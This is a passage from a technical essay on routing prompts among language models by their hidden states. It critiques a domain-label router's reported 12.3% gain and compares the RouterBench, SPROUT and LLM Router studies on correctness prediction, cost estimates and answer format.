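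Multiple-choice accuracy may be the wrong outcome to measure, since subject clusters fade in the later layers and the final state has to produce only a letter. Words with different meanings in different fields would make a better steering test. For example, a discharge can be a release from a debt in law, and a fluid or a patient's departure from hospital in medicine. One would ask the model "What is a discharge?", add the difference between the law and medical averages in a middle layer with α = 1, and measure how much the probability of each definition changes. The controls would be random vectors and the difference between two other domains' averages, scaled to the same length.

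The wording of the answers also matters. Steering has changed which meaning the model retrieves if the model now defines a discharge as release from a debt, but only the style if the model gives a medical definition with a few legal words added.

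## Choosing a model by its hidden states

Routing means choosing which of several models should answer a prompt. A company might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or legal questions to a model fine-tuned on law. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing from cascading, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks poor. A router usually decides before any model responds, so it has only the prompt and records of how the models performed in the past.

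Hidden states suit choosing a model because they are available before the answer is generated. In *IntroLM* (2026), a small model processes the prompt and scores how likely it is to answer correctly. If the score is high enough, the small model generates the answer from the states it has already computed. Otherwise, a larger model processes the prompt from the beginning, and only the small model's prefill is wasted.

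Hipolito Garcia and colleagues use routing to show that their domain representations have practical value. They reason that if hidden states reveal a prompt's domain, and each domain has a model that answers its questions best, a router that reads hidden states should raise accuracy. Accuracy rose in their experiment, but correct domain labels can't have been the reason.

### The 12.3% gain

Their router runs Phi-3-mini on the prompt and feeds the raw hidden states to a network with three fully connected layers, which classifies the prompt as mathematics, biomedicine, law or humanities. A fixed mapping then sends mathematics prompts to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned for mathematics, biomedicine prompts to one fine-tuned for medicine, and law and humanities prompts to the original. The researchers chose these pairings by testing the models on MMLU questions. They also tested a version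 tuned for emotional conversation but didn't assign it a domain.

They trained the network on 4,000 MMLU prompts and compared it with other ways of picking the domain. One was a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the text of the same prompts. Another compared a prompt's sentence embedding with 1,000 examples from each domain. The table gives the percentage of questions the chosen models answered correctly, with each row's average in the last column.

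| How the router picks the domain | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | MedMCQA | USMLE | CaseHOLD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No router, mapped model (baseline) | 68.3 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| Network on Phi-3 hidden states | 66.5 | 56.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 49.2 | 39.5 |
| DeBERTa on the text | 66.8 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 22.8 | 48.7 | 35.0 |
| Sentence embeddings | 65.8 | 37.4 | 6.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 48.0 | 34.7 |
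| Network on DeBERTa hidden states | 63.0 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| Language model writes the label | 64.8 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 23.2 | 48.0 | 30.1 |

The hidden-state router averages 4.3 points (12.3%) above the baseline. The paper's row for sentence embeddings contains an error. It lists an average of 33.6 and a change of −9.2%, but the six scores average 34.7, which is 1.6% below the baseline. Even an average of 33.6 would be only 4.5% below the baseline, not 9.2%.

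Scores rose by 16.0 points on GSM8K and 8.7 on MATH, and these two mathematics datasets account for 95% of the net improvement. The average on the other four datasets went from 41.4 to 41.7. MedMCQA is of little use for comparing routers, since its questions have four options and every row is within about two points of the 25% expected from guessing.

### A perfect domain classifier would only tie

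The paper's text describes the baseline as the mapped model, "the model that performs best within each domain", and the table's caption gives a similar description. For GSM8K, that is the mathematics model. A classifier that recognised every GSM8K problem as mathematics would send them all to this model and match its score of exactly 40.0%. A perfect domain classifier would also match the baseline on every other dataset, so its improvement would be 0%.

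As noted earlier, the router must have labelled at least 16% of the GSM8K problems as biomedical, legal or humanities. This mistake is plausible because the network had been trained only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K consists of short word problems about things like bolts of fibre, with no answer options.

The mistakes helped because another model was apparently better at these problems. Suppose the router sent away a share s of them, without regard to which ones the mathematics model would get wrong. If the other models answered a fraction a of those correctly, then

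0.40 × (1 − s) + a × s = 0.56, so a = 0.40 + 0.16 / s

Since s is at most 1, a is at least 0.56. At least one of the other two models would then have scored 56% or more if it had answered every GSM8K problem without a router. The assumption is reasonable because the network learned domain labels and had no information about which answers were right. Separate GSM8K scores for the original Phi-3-mini and the medical version would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give them.

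The bottom row of the table shows that mislabelling can also lower accuracy. When a language model wrote the label, GSM8K accuracy fell to 11.8%, presumably because many problems went to a model that handled them badly. The score therefore depends heavily on which model receives the mislabelled prompts.

Of the routers, the fine-tuned DeBERTa looks most like a good domain classifier. Outside MMLU, its scores are all within half a point of the baseline, as they would be if it had labelled nearly every prompt correctly, though the paper counts this as failing to match the baseline. On MMLU, where the mapping was most reliable, DeBERTa lost 1.5 points and the hidden-state network lost 1.8. The paper doesn't report labelling accuracy, and it can't be calculated from these losses.

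Hipolito Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations for beating the fine-tuned models. The first, that those models had overfitted to their training data, fits the GSM8K result well. The second, that hidden states carry richer information about the domain, does not fit it, because richer information should have produced fewer mislabelled mathematics problems. They conclude that model selection should move away from rigid domain labels. I agree, but their own router outputs one of four domain labels and looks up the model in a fixed mapping.

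### How much a domain label is worth

Even with perfect domain labels, a domain router sends every prompt in a domain to the same model. Suppose that, of 100 medical questions, 60 need recall and 40 need calculation, as the drug-trial problem does. A medical model gets 80% of the recall questions and 30% of the calculations right, while a general model gets 60% and 70%. The medical model would answer 60 questions correctly (48 + 12) and the general model 64 (36 + 28), so the domain router would send all 100 to the general model. A router that could predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly would send the recall questions to the medical model and the calculations to the general one, for 76 correct answers (48 + 28).

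Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, provide data for measuring what such labels add. They used two collections of recorded answers: RouterBench, with 34,771 prompts from seven datasets and 11 models, and SPROUT, with 43,887 prompts from six datasets and 13 models. They score each choice of model by its utility:

utility = reward − λ × cost

The reward runs from 0 to 1 and is usually just whether the answer was right. The cost is in dollars, and λ sets how much a dollar matters. At λ = 10, a correct answer that costs one cent has a utility of 0.9. They average over 13 values of λ, from 0 to 500. These are the results on RouterBench when the training and test prompts come from the same datasets:

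| Rule for choosing the model | Cost ignored (λ = 0) | Average over λ |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 0.7922 | 0.6994 |
| Best model for each dataset | 0.7925 | 0.7212 |
| Best model for each dataset and subject | 0.7916 | 0.7229 |
| Best on the 100 most similar prompts, text embeddings | 0.7925 | 0.7282 |
| Best on the 100 most similar prompts, hidden states | 0.7952 | 0.7352 |
| Best model for each prompt, in hindsight | 0.9194 | 0.9033 |

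The subjects are mainly MMLU's 57, so the third row is close to a test of domain as a routing signal. Adding the subject to the dataset raised average utility by 0.0017, but slightly lowered it when cost was ignored, probably because one strong model was best, or nearly best, in most subjects. Subject labels could help more in a pool of specialised models.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a related label. It tested 14 models on 294 queries covering seven task types and three languages. Choosing a correct model for each query whenever one existed would have produced 31 more correct answers than the best single model, and choosing by task type alone gained 19 of those 31. The 19 is probably somewhat too high, because this method picked the best of the 14 models for each task type using the same answers it was scored on.

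A router doesn't need a chat model's hidden states to get these labels. Torti and colleagues trained a logistic regression on text embeddings, and it identified the correct RouterBench dataset for 99.97% of new prompts. For the finer groups, which are mostly MMLU subjects, it was correct 93.9% of the time. Since most prompts outside MMLU have no finer label, this implies an accuracy of about 85% on the 57 MMLU subjects. Sorting prompts into four broad domains should be easier than identifying their subjects.

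### Predicting which model will be right

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, drop the domain label and estimate each candidate's probability of answering correctly. The hidden states come from a separate open model, the encoder, so the method also works for closed models whose states are inaccessible. They take the encoder's last-token state from a layer in its upper half and typically compress it to 100 numbers. To choose the layer, they compare the prompts that a candidate answered correctly with those it got wrong:

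J = |μ(right) − μ(wrong)|² / (variance of right + variance of wrong)

Here μ is the average state of each group, and the variances are summed over all coordinates. A high J means the groups lie far apart relative to their spread. A small network called SharedTrunkNet then takes the compressed states and outputs one probability per candidate.

Varshney and colleagues tested it on three pools of models, using answers from *LLMRouterBench* (2026) for the first two. In that benchmark, several recent routers, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. The text-based router below is the strongest of those they compared in detail.

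| Pool | Best single model | Text-based router | Hidden-state router | Perfect choice | AUROC, text | AUROC, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 73.9% | 75.4% | 92.0% | 0.760 | 0.826 |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% | 0.807 | 0.882 |

In the first pool, the router closed 46% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice, and running the encoder added less than 1% to the cost of answering. Hidden states predicted correctness clearly better than text in all three pools, but they improved the accuracy of the answers much less consistently. In paired comparisons, the hidden-state router's best accuracy was 3.0 points higher than the text router's for the large models, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.3. For the small models the interval reached zero,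 and for the mixed pool the lead was 0.1 points.

### Difficulty is easier to predict than the winner

Better predictions of whether each model will answer correctly may not change which model is chosen if they mostly reflect how hard the question is. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Model A gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and model B gets 80% and 20%. A predictor based only on whether a question is easy has an AUROC of 0.81 for A and 0.80 for B. But it always ranks A first, so a router using it does no better than sending every question to A.

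Torti and colleagues predicted each model's reward from similar prompts, once using text embeddings and once using hidden states. Compared with text embeddings, hidden states cut the squared error by 13.6% on RouterBench and 22.2% on SPROUT. These reductions fell to 5.8% and 2.4% after they subtracted each prompt's average reward across the models, which removes the difficulty the models share.

When Varshney and colleagues predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would answer correctly, they got an AUROC of 0.826 from its own hidden states and 0.886 from those of a much larger encoder, Qwen3.5-122B. For Nemotron Nano, the figures were 0.750 and 0.883. This also suggests that the signal is not mainly information about a model's own weaknesses, because the model's own states should then have been the better source. A larger model's states may better encode how hard a question is. If so, the comparison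 with text embeddings from small models would be weaker evidence for hidden states themselves, because model size could explain part of the difference.

Predictions of correctness carry over to new domains, whereas a domain classifier trained only on science questions has no label for history. Varshney and colleagues trained their router on 4,722 science and technology questions, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on humanities and social science questions, compared with 88.9% after training on all subjects. Their table lists smaller losses, of about 0.4 points, for two text-based routers, although they call their own router's loss the smallest. The table doesn't give the best single model's accuracy on those questions, so routing may have contributed little to the high score. Accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* fell from 44.3% to 32.9% when they left it out of training.

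### Routing prompts from an unseen dataset

Torti and colleagues also held out each dataset in turn, which is a harder test for a router that relies on similar prompts. Their simplest method finds the 100 training prompts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new prompt's vector. It averages each model's rewards and costs on those prompts, then picks the model with the highest estimated utility.

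They compared vectors of about the same size from two sources. One was GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The other was the last-token state at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. GTE's vector is also a hidden state, taken from its final layer, so the comparison is between hidden states from differently trained models at different depths.

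| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest prompts, text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Same, but only prompts with the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| 100 nearest prompts, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted average over datasets, text embeddings | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Weighted average over datasets, hidden states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |
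| SharedTrunkNet, hidden states | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

Choosing a model based on the nearest prompts by text embedding worked no better than always using the same model. Most of these neighbours came from a single other dataset (78% on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT), which was seldom the one that best predicted the models' relative performance. Hidden states found more useful neighbours. On RouterBench, 99.9% of them had the same answer format as the prompt (multiple choice or free text), compared with 76.4% of those found by text embedding. On SPROUT, the figures were 90.2% and 58.9%.

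About 88% of the gain on RouterBench came from GSM8K, where average utility rose from 0.41 to 0.57. Using hidden states instead of text embeddings changed which prompts were nearest to GSM8K's. The neighbours had come mainly from MMLU, whose questions also include mathematics but need only a letter as the answer, and now came mainly from a programming benchmark and a set of open-ended chat prompts. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also report a result for many datasets that depends largely on GSM8K.

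Much of the gain on RouterBench comes from better cost estimates. Replacing only the cost estimates with those from hidden states raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while replacing only the reward estimates raised it to 0.6754. Neighbouring prompts that need only a one-letter answer probably make every model look cheap, so the router picks an expensive model for a problem that needs a long solution. When cost was ignored, hidden states lowered the score slightly, from 0.7900 to 0.7854. On SPROUT, most of the gain comes from better reward estimates. No router beat the best single model on unseen datasets in either benchmark when cost was ignored.

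The weighted average in the table resembles domain routing. A logistic regression estimates how much a prompt resembles each training dataset, and the router weights the models' average results on those datasets accordingly. Unlike the fixed mapping of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues, the router can draw on several datasets and uses measured results for every model. On RouterBench, the weighted average with text embeddings did as well as the nearest-neighbour rule with hidden states, so improving the rule helped as much as changing the vectors. SharedTrunkNet, which predicts utility for each prompt directly, won on SPROUT and lost on RouterBench.

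The choice of layer mattered little. Torti and colleagues picked layer 21 after an exploratory analysis of RouterBench, which could have biased the RouterBench results in that layer's favour, so they repeated the test on every layer from 15 to 28. The nearest-neighbour rule beat text embeddings at all of them, with utilities of 0.687 to 0.704 on RouterBench and 0.764 to 0.777 on SPROUT. They did not run this test on the first half of the model.

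### When format is part of the signal

Answer format is a confound for a domain probe, but it can help a router choose a model. "Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit? A) Yes B) No" and "Explain to my tenant why I am keeping the deposit" are both about law, so a router given only the domain could not distinguish them. The first requires one letter, while the second requires several paragraphs, which cost more to generate and may suit a different model.

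Answer format is also only part of the signal. Restricting text embeddings to neighbours with the same answer format recovered 92% of the hidden states' advantage on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT. The restriction also changes which datasets can supply neighbours, so even the 92% can't be attributed to format alone. Torti and colleagues have not identified what accounts for the rest.

A good router should therefore respond to changes in the task, such as asking for an explanation instead of a letter, and normally ignore changes in layout, such as replacing "Answer:" with "A:". But small layout changes can greatly alter a model's accuracy, as the example with the two colons showed. If a layout lowers one candidate's accuracy but not another's, the best choice of model depends on the layout.

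None of the three routing studies reports how rewording a request affects the router's choices. Testing this would require collecting every candidate model's answers to each wording, since the best model may change too. The test should measure the utility lost through changed choices, because switching between two models that would both have answered correctly at the same price loses no utility.
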